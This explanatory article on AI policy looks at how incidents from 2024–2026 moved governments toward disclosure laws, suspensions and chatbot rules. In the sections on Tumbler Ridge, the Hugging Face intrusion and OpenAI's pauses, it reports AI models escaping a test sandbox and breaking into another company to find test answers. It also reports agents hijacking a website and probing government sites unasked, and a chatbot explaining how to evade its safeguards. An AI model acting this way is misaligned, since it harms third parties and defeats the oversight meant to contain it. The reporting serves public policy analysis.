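# How large an AI incident would have to be to bring a halt, licensing or nationalization: the evidence of 2024–2026 and of earlier disasters

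## What is a halt, a licence or a nationalization, and how could an incident cause one?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a halt is a government order that stops the development or release of a whole class of models. Licensing requires developers to get government approval before they train or release a model. In a nationalization, the state takes ownership or operating control of a company or a whole industry. Proposals for these measures usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come largely from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As of December 2026 the United States had imposed none of the three, though in June it caused one company to switch off its two newest models for about two weeks.

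People who work on AI policy often expect an accident to change this. They hope politicians will do what they previously would not once something concrete happens, because until then the worst dangers of AI sound abstract or like science fiction. That is a reasonable guess, but an accident can also lead only to a hearing, and a halt needs the agreement of very different people than a hearing does.

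### Seven responses and who can impose them

Governments have milder options too. In rough order of strength, and for the United States, they look like this:

| Response | What it does | Who would have to act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing or inquiry | Puts executives and officials under public questioning | A congressional committee, an agency or the president | Days to weeks |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies promise to test or share their models | The White House and the companies | Weeks to months |
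| Disclosure law | Developers must report dangerous capabilities or incidents | Congress or a state legislature | Months to years |
| Suspension | Stops one product or company for a time | An agency that already holds the power | Hours |
| Licensing | Bars training or release without prior approval | Congress, then an agency | Months to years, plus time to write the rules |
| Halt | Stops a whole class of models | Congress, or possibly an agency, one company at a time | Probably months to years |
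| Nationalization | Gives the state ownership or control | Congress, or the company by agreement | Months to years, less if the company agrees |

A harsher measure does not necessarily take longer to impose. A suspension is much harsher than a disclosure law, yet one agency can order it in an afternoon, while a federal disclosure law needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. How long a statute takes depends heavily on the shock behind it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed an aviation security law in about two months. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, the Oil Pollution Act took until August 1990. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) treats the spill as an event that brought about change, because it broke a long deadlock. An executive order is quicker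 than a statute because the president only has to sign it, but it mostly directs agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them.

The mildest responses on the list are easy to bring about. A committee chair can usually call a hearing without a vote of the full chamber, while a voluntary commitment takes some bargaining. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking for voluntary government review of new models, and by early August the leading companies had agreed to a framework for it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so the public can't check what the companies promised.

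Disclosure laws are the first legally binding response, and states can pass them before Congress does. California and New York have already passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). In Congress, a House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

There is one real case of suspension. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

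*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the probable legal route, which is export control. Under a 2018 law, the US Commerce Department decides which technology may go abroad. It can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without first publishing a draft and taking comments as it would for an ordinary rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

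The legal basis for the controls is open to doubt. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, which is why the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access. A company that challenged the controls in court might have won. Anthropic complied but disputed the facts in public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the controls were lifted about two weeks later, and that the company promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release.

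The Commerce Department had, or could plausibly claim, standing authority, which is a legal power, already in force when an accident happens, to stop a product. A bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would create a more explicit power by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

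Licensing is harder, because a president probably cannot create it alone. In the June order, the White House stated that nothing in the testing section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in NPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). A president could sign a different order after a disaster, but Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked at which existing statutes might support even compulsory testing, which is weaker than a licence, and found none that fits well.

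Their main candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government steer private industry for national defence. It allows the president to prioritise defence contracts, provide loans and grants for critical goods, and collect information from firms. President Biden used the act in 2023 to require AI model testing, but Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Ball and Frazier think the information power is meant for finding weak points in supply chains, and that compelled vetting of a commercial model would go beyond that purpose. They also dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act, arguing that courts would be unlikely to accept the interpretation required.

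LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum, assesses the same material somewhat more favourably. It lists the Defense Production Act, the export rules and the emergency powers act among the promising tools for achieving some oversight goals, but concludes that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation. Recent Supreme Court doctrine supports that conclusion, since the justices now expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic weight, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If the First Amendment protects models or their outputs, a licensing office would also need clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a court.

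Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block is weaker than licensing. A company that needs a licence must wait until an official approves, but under a blocking power it may go ahead unless an official objects, so a slow or timid agency lets the model through. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a blocking power days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

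No American official has a clear power to halt a whole class of models, though Congress could create that power. The government could also conceivably send every company the letter that Anthropic got. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues roughly that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new frontier releases. But export rules govern who gets access to a technology, and they would not obviously stop a company from training its next model with American staff.

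Nationalization can also happen in two ways. A company can agree to give or sell the government a stake. In June 2026 Trump spoke warmly of partial government ownership of AI companies, calling it a "partnership" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The government could instead take a company against its will, but that would very likely need an act of Congress, and the Constitution would require the government to pay for the company. The Defense Production Act can make a company fill the government's orders first, but that falls short of ownership.

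### Warning shots and focusing events

Writers on AI usually call the expected accident a warning shot. In the broad sense, a warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger credible to the public or to officials, whether or not it causes harm itself. The entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that makes people more worried about the next one, and uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern. Others insist that a warning shot must harm no one, just as a literal warning shot hits no one. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists half a dozen such terms and notes that people use them inconsistently. The broad sense is more useful for a question about governments, since the letter of June 2026 followed a demonstration that someone could get round Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic said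 it knew of no resulting harm.

Political scientists have an older and better-tested idea, the "focusing event". The term comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (1984), which applies it to crises and disasters, but also to powerful symbols and policymakers' own experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a definable place or group of people, or reveals that such harm could come. The public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same time. Birkland also writes of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold attention.

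In his larger theory, Kingdon described three streams that run through government mostly independently of one another. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts and officials work up proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, party majorities, interest groups and the public mood. Now and then all three meet, and a policy window opens for a short time.

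Suppose a city's water utility lets an AI agent control the chemicals it adds to the supply. In March the agent acts on a faulty sensor reading and poisons the water, killing nineteen people within two days. The country learns of it within hours, and investigators publish the agent's logs that week, so everyone knows whose model it was. The public now sees a problem, and a proposal to address it already exists. A bill requiring federal approval before a model may run public infrastructure has been in a Senate committee for a year, fully drafted. The committee's chair comes from the state where the poisoning happened, elections are eight months away, and the president wants to sign something, so the bill becomes law by July.

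The same nineteen deaths could have led to a different outcome in this story. Without the logs, the utility and the sensor's maker would share the blame, and the state would end up with new rules about sensors. Without the draft bill, Congress would hold hearings while its staff started writing one, which would be ready only long after news coverage had ended. If the president opposed the bill, it would need two-thirds of both houses to become law.

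Birkland found something similar in real cases. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises the finding that events do not open policy windows automatically, and that it matters whether the public already cared about the field, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. DeLeo and colleagues add that one-off events tend not to open windows, and that experience with a problem usually has to build up over several events. More attention can also work against change. School shootings in the United States reliably get onto the agenda but seldom lead to new law, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

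A proposal that reaches the agenda must also still pass. Later theorists, whom Signé reviews, split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal or at least a commitment, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether it passes. Most of the responses in the table have to get through both. A suspension under standing authority skips the decision window, which largely explains how it could happen within hours.

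### Why one number will not do

The question of how large an AI incident would have to be therefore divides into seven, one for each response. What combination of deaths, visibility and attribution would make that response likely, given the powers and draft laws in place when the event happens? Visibility means how many people learn of the event, how fast, and how vividly. Attribution means how far officials and the public accept that AI caused the harm, and whose AI it was.

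The attention an incident gets depends on more than the damage it does. The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two cyberattacks that had nothing to do with AI. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it led to petrol queues, panic buying and White House involvement. For a warning shot to work, according to the essay, people also have to believe that AI was responsible, whether or not it was. And they have to turn against AI development as a result, which they may not do if the obvious remedy for an AI-driven cyberattack is more AI in cyberdefence. Its authors already favour an immediate halt and want to discourage waiting for a disaster, so their pessimism about warning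 shots suits their case, but their criteria are close to Birkland's.

A threshold based on deaths alone does not fit known cases. AI Impacts judges that the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure, yet decades passed before anyone began building another new nuclear plant in the United States. COVID-19 killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but AI Impacts records no significant change in policy on risky virus research. One reason is that the origin of the virus remains in dispute, so the deaths cannot be firmly attributed to such research. DeLeo and colleagues add that the pandemic, though it took over the agenda of Congress, did not behave like a focusing event because it came on slowly and struck everywhere.

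The legal powers available to officials also change over time. If the water accident had happened in December 2026, officials wanting to act that week would have had to stretch the export rules or some other existing power to cover a product sold to an American city. If Congress passes the House shutdown bill before such an accident, the Department of Homeland Security might be able to act the same day. Licensing would still depend on Congress, and on whether the Senate's draft, or something stronger, was ready for a vote.

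## Which harms to people changed AI law in 2024–2026?

Between 2024 and 2026, the number of people hurt by an AI harm was a poor predictor of how governments responded. The harms that changed the law were small compared with a mining disaster or a plane crash. A handful of suicides led a dozen American states to regulate chatbots, and three countries blocked a product over fake sexual pictures, which had killed nobody. Fraudsters using cloned voices have probably hurt far more people, but lawmakers have done little about them.

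### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording made with AI. In October 2023 a boy at a high school in Aledo, Texas, used an AI tool to turn ordinary photographs of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and several of her friends into nudes, which he shared on Snapchat. That month, girls at a school in Westfield, New Jersey, discovered that classmates had done the same to them. In January 2024 explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew tens of millions of views. AI's role in these cases was clear without an investigation, because the victims had never posed for the pictures.

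Snapchat left the Aledo pictures up for months, until Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, intervened for the family. In 2024 Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to set up a process for removing deepfakes, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The ban on publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or fake, took effect when President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025. The requirement that platforms remove images within 48 hours of a valid request took effect a year later, according to the law firm McNees.

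The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the platforms' duties in May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). It also wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which undress people in photographs, and threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The act doesn't outlaw these tools, so the FTC objected instead that the companies gave victims no way to request removal.

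The second wave of deepfakes came from one large company, Elon Musk's xAI. In late December 2025 users found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress women and children on request. Separate analyses by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The source was again immediately clear, since Grok posted many of the results on X under its own name.

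Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, on the weekend of 10 January (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). The Philippines followed within days. It lifted its ban after about a week, when xAI promised to modify the tool (heise online, *Sexual deepfakes*), and Malaysia lifted its own soon afterwards. Indonesia kept its ban until 1 February, when X promised to comply with the country's laws (AFP, *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026). Indonesian officials said they would reimpose the ban if they found new violations.

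Other governments were slower to take coercive action. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X and could have asked a court to make internet providers block the site, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. India sent X a formal notice and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

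The three blocks are real suspensions, and they came within weeks because the ministries already had powers to block websites. The governments also gave up little by imposing them, since none of the three countries has a frontier AI company and xAI could end each ban by changing one feature.

Minnesota went further in 2026 and banned nudification technology itself. In July xAI sued to overturn the law. Masnick (2026), who writes for the site Techdirt and dislikes both Musk and Grok, thinks the suit is justified because the ban is far too broad.

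### Suicides after long conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had confided in a companion chatbot, a program that imitates a friend or partner and remembers past conversations. The chatbot, on Character.AI, played a character from a television series. According to court documents that the ABA Journal summarises, he told it about his suicidal thoughts and it encouraged him. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents say ChatGPT coached him.

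In both cases the families found the conversations after the death and made them public by suing. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, and the Raines sued in August 2025. A suicide usually has many causes, and OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. But anyone could read the logs, which were much more persuasive than a statistic would have been. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case on undisclosed terms, so no court will rule on whether the chatbot caused that death.

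Nobody knows how many such deaths there have been. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them presumably would have been in distress anyway, and some may have got help, so the figure does not measure harm.

New York and California passed the first companion-chatbot laws in 2025. California's SB 243 requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to follow safety rules with users who show suicidal thoughts, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. An injured user can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025, citing "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech" (California Governor's Office,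 2025).

By September 2026, twelve US states had enacted laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. Most also add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content.

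California legislated again on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed a package that, among other things, limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Adam's mother, Maria Raine, attended the event with a photograph of her son (Associated Press, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026).

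Congress has moved more slowly. Garcia and the Raines testified to a Senate committee in September 2025, and the next month Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. K-12 Dive reported that the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to check every chatbot user's age, and impose criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offence. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office, reports that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched. The bill then had to wait for time on the Senate floor.

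In June the House passed a wider package on children's online safety by 267 to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced a rival package, which would also make AI companies offer family accounts that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, says the two chambers are heading for a showdown over liability.

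The companies acted sooner than Congress. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, one day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. No law then in force required Character.AI to give up this group of customers.

### Shootings and bombings

In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said within a week that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others, and investigators said that he too had consulted an AI chat program. Neither attack led to an AI law. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given the Las Vegas attacker only information already on the internet, and it is hard to justify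 an AI law by citing an attack when the attacker might have found the same information with a search engine.

In February 2026, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students at the secondary school, and then herself. Later that month the press reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in 2025 over violent content and had decided not to tell the police. So from the start, the complaint in Canada was partly about what the company knew. In September the magazine Mother Jones published details of the alleged conversations, in which ChatGPT discussed a classroom shooting and explained how to get round its own safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

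The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026 (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The bill would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly. They would have to lower the risk that their chatbots produce harmful content, and set up protocols for users who seem close to suicide, self-harm or violence. The government's online harms bill of 2024, which died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, had already proposed a similar duty for social media and a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it.

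After the Mother Jones report, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others, and pointed to C-34. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised only that Parliament would deal with the issue that session.

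By 5 December 2026 the House of Commons committee studying C-34 had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge, suicide and self-harm when defending it. But C-34 is not simply a response to Tumbler Ridge, since the loudest arguments have been about banning under-16s from social media and about the definition of online hate.

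American states have mostly addressed violence linked to chatbots by widening their rules on suicide. Tobey and colleagues found that several of the twelve laws extend the crisis protocols to violence against others. They also say that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs keep filing cases that blame chatbots for violence as well as self-harm.

### Fraud and cloned voices

In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call on which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. Most victims lose far less, and few make the news. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses to internet crime for 2024 but did not say how much involved AI. Those losses would have been hard to separate, because someone who gets a panicked call from a supposed grandson often can't tell whether the voice is cloned or an accomplice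 is imitating him.

The quickest American response to any harm in this section was nevertheless to robocalls that used a cloned voice. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden urged them not to vote. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. It later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million.

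Lawmakers and regulators have paid less attention to people who lose their savings to scams. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending its ban on impersonating businesses and government to cover the impersonation of private individuals. In September 2026 the agency was asking the public whether to update the impersonation rule to address platforms' part in scams. Tennessee passed a law against voice cloning in March 2024, but mainly to protect musicians, whom the recording industry supported.

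### What the successful cases have in common

The dates show how little the death toll had to do with speed. The deaths below leave out the perpetrator's.

| Event | Deaths | First binding response afterwards | Delay | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire calls, January 2024 | 0 | Federal ruling on AI voices in automated calls | 18 days | Existing law |
| Grok images, from late December 2025 | 0 | Indonesia's block | About two weeks | Existing law |
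| School deepfakes, October 2023 | 0 | Take It Down Act | 19 months | New law |
| Death of Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | 1 | New York's companion-chatbot law | 15 months | New law |
| Death of Adam Raine, April 2025 | 1 | California's SB 243 | 6 months | New law |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 8 | None yet, C-34 is in committee | 10 months so far | New law |

Officials who already had the authority to act did so within three weeks, although nobody had died. New legislation usually took more than a year. The exception is the Raine case, where a state senator had already introduced a bill, SB 243, in January 2025, three months before Adam died. That fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window.

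The cases that produced laws also had identifiable victims. Most of them were children, and their parents were willing to testify repeatedly. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a February 2026 installation in Los Angeles that displayed giant smartphones with pictures of 50 children who had died because of online harm. The cases usually had a named product to blame and a fix that anyone could explain in a sentence. Fraud cases have almost none of these features. Their victims are mostly adults, many are ashamed, and they rarely learn which company's software the caller used.

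These features tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from half a dozen cases which matters most. Tumbler Ridge is a useful check because children died, a product was named and there were eight times as many deaths as in the Raine case, yet Canada still has no law. One reason may be that a person pulled the trigger, which spreads the blame to guns, the police and mental health care. Another is that the government put chatbots into a large bill that was also disputed for several unrelated reasons.

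Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that every new technology sets off a reflex to "protect the children". Ambrose works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. In Ambrose's view, the nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures come more from a habit formed over social media than from new worry about AI. That seems at least half right, since many of the bills borrow age checks and content limits from social media laws, and the Canadian bill adds chatbots to one such law.

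### Were these laws simply cheap for the industry?

A more cynical explanation is that these laws passed because they cost AI companies almost nothing. The best evidence is from California, where the legislature passed two chatbot bills in September 2025 and Governor Newsom signed only the weaker one. PYMNTS reported that the other, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, with a penalty of $25,000 per violation. Technology companies warned that the bill would push their investment elsewhere. Newsom vetoed it, writing that the state could not prepare young people for AI by keeping them from using it. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, judged that the governor had largely sided with the industry.

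The companies then tried to shape the laws of other states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six chatbot bills from early 2026 that closely resembled Oregon's new law but were easier on companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could have covered Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Google had publicly supported three of the six. In September, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that companies were still trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. Meta, Google and Snap also endorsed the Take It Down Act.

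But low cost can't be the whole explanation. Requiring voice-cloning services to verify consent would cost the big AI companies very little, yet Congress still hasn't passed such a rule to protect fraud victims. Laws have also become stricter since the veto. Connecticut now forbids companies to offer minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, which is close to the test that Newsom rejected. The industry supported the Colorado bill that worried Transformer's sources, yet Colorado's law now requires companies to make a reasonable effort to estimate users' ages. xAI is suing Minnesota over its law, which suggests that the law is costly to the company.

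A visible victim probably prompts legislators to write a bill, and the cost to industry largely determines which version survives the first attempt. Companies have had to accept slightly more regulation after each further death. Even the strictest of these laws is trivial compared with a halt. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business or other narrow uses, and none stops a company from training a model or selling it to adults. It is still untested whether a sympathetic victim would be enough to pass a law that would cost the industry tens of billions of dollars.

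### Why nobody got a licence or a halt

Licensing frontier models would not have prevented most of these harms. The boy in Aledo did not need a frontier model to make a fake nude, and Setzer's chatbot was dangerous because of the role it played and the hours he spent with it. The obvious remedies were to take the picture down, switch off the feature or keep children away from the product. It is hard to see how a halt to the training of new models would have protected these children.

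Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed licensing in September 2023, in a framework that would have required companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced general-purpose models. When the bereaved parents came to Washington two years later, the same two senators responded with the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors, rather than licensing.

The Trump administration also treated protecting children from chatbots separately from regulating frontier models. It disclaimed any power to license frontier models, but MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that it asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from chatbots. Republican states such as Idaho and Nebraska could therefore pass chatbot laws without opposing the president on AI in general.

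Prior approval has nonetheless appeared in limited forms. Tobey and colleagues note that states usually require companies to have the suicide protocols in place before offering a chatbot there, though no official has to inspect the protocols first. Canada's bill comes closer to a licence. It would bar large social media services from giving accounts to under-16s until the new Digital Safety Commission had approved their safety plans. The approval would cover a service's young users and would not affect which models a company may build.

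## How far did events without deaths move governments in 2026?

Suicides and fake nudes led to rules about chatbots and image tools, but the events that got Washington arguing about frontier models killed nobody. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos because it was so good at hacking, and in July some OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. These two events helped bring about an executive order, a White House task force, an accord with six companies and several serious bills. But by 6 December no new federal law bound frontier developers, and the year's only coercive order had lasted two weeks.

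### Mythos and the June order

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration mostly treated AI regulation as a burden on an industry that had to stay ahead of China's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces this view through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order of December 2025 and the legislative recommendations of March 2026. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), officials spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

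In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find flaws in software. Because this ability helps intruders as well as people repairing software, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their own systems first. On 2 June it extended access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Bullock dates the change in what administration officials said and did to the April announcement.

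Nobody had used Mythos in a known attack. Officials probably took the warning seriously because Anthropic was holding back a product it could have sold, although a sceptic could reply that calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising. The danger was also familiar. Governments have worried about hackers for decades, and their own networks run on ordinary, flawed software, so officials could want an early look at the model without believing in a machine takeover.

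Trump postponed a first version of the executive order in May and signed a milder one on 2 June. Both versions made government review of new models voluntary. The first asked companies to allow 90 days for the review, and the signed order asks for 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quotes Politico calling the change the industry's "latest victory". Frontier companies now release a new model every few months, so a 90-day wait could use up much of the time in which a model leads the market.

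Much of the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computers. It directed the budget office to look for grant money for AI tools that detect software flaws, and the personnel office to widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The section on frontier models gave several departments 60 days to act. That deadline fell on 1 August, about when the leading companies agreed to the unpublished review framework.

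The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes an administration struggling to devise a clear policy on AI oversight. The struggle was obvious ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, even though the government had just disclaimed any licensing requirement. In less than three months, without a death or even a known injury, federal policy had moved from fighting state safety laws to suspending a product, the only step in that shift that bound a company.

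### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and its products kept working.

Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose AI was responsible. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI set off an investigation, which linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. OpenAI's first account (2026) named two kinds of model, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, which it later said it had never intended to release. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) stresses OpenAI's admission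 that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off during the test.

Attribution took five days from the first announcement, which is very quick for a cyberattack. Nobody had to argue about whether AI was to blame, because the developer, OpenAI, had the logs and admitted responsibility. But the public depended on OpenAI to disclose this. On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet.

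OpenAI had also missed earlier signs in the Hugging Face case. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, admits that an internal team had noticed related behaviour in late May, but that the people who handled a security incident in early July did not recognise its importance. The company later found that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published their own investigation on 26 August.

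OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The term fits in its broad sense, because the event did little harm but made a larger danger, AI agents acting outside human control, much easier to believe in. OpenAI had some interest in using the term, since a warning to the whole industry sounds better than a failure at one company. But its account also describes in detail unflattering mistakes that few companies would invent.

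The intrusion was clear but much less visible. It did not empty petrol stations or shut hospitals, so most people could learn of it only from the news. Those who followed it closely were mainly other AI companies, security specialists and politicians who already worked on AI.

### OpenAI pauses twice

OpenAI reacted faster than any government. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced both measures on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, and said the largest planned training run was still on hold.

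The intrusion was only one of the reasons. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that took no part in the break-in, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework, and it delayed the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier company committed to slowing one of its own models because of what it could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September. Irwin describes the model as much harder to monitor than its predecessors and says some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned".

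The second pause began around 25 September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents did things nobody had asked them to do while searching federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, adds that the evaluation group Transluce reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The company promised to resume training only when confident in additional safeguards, and expected to pause again in future.

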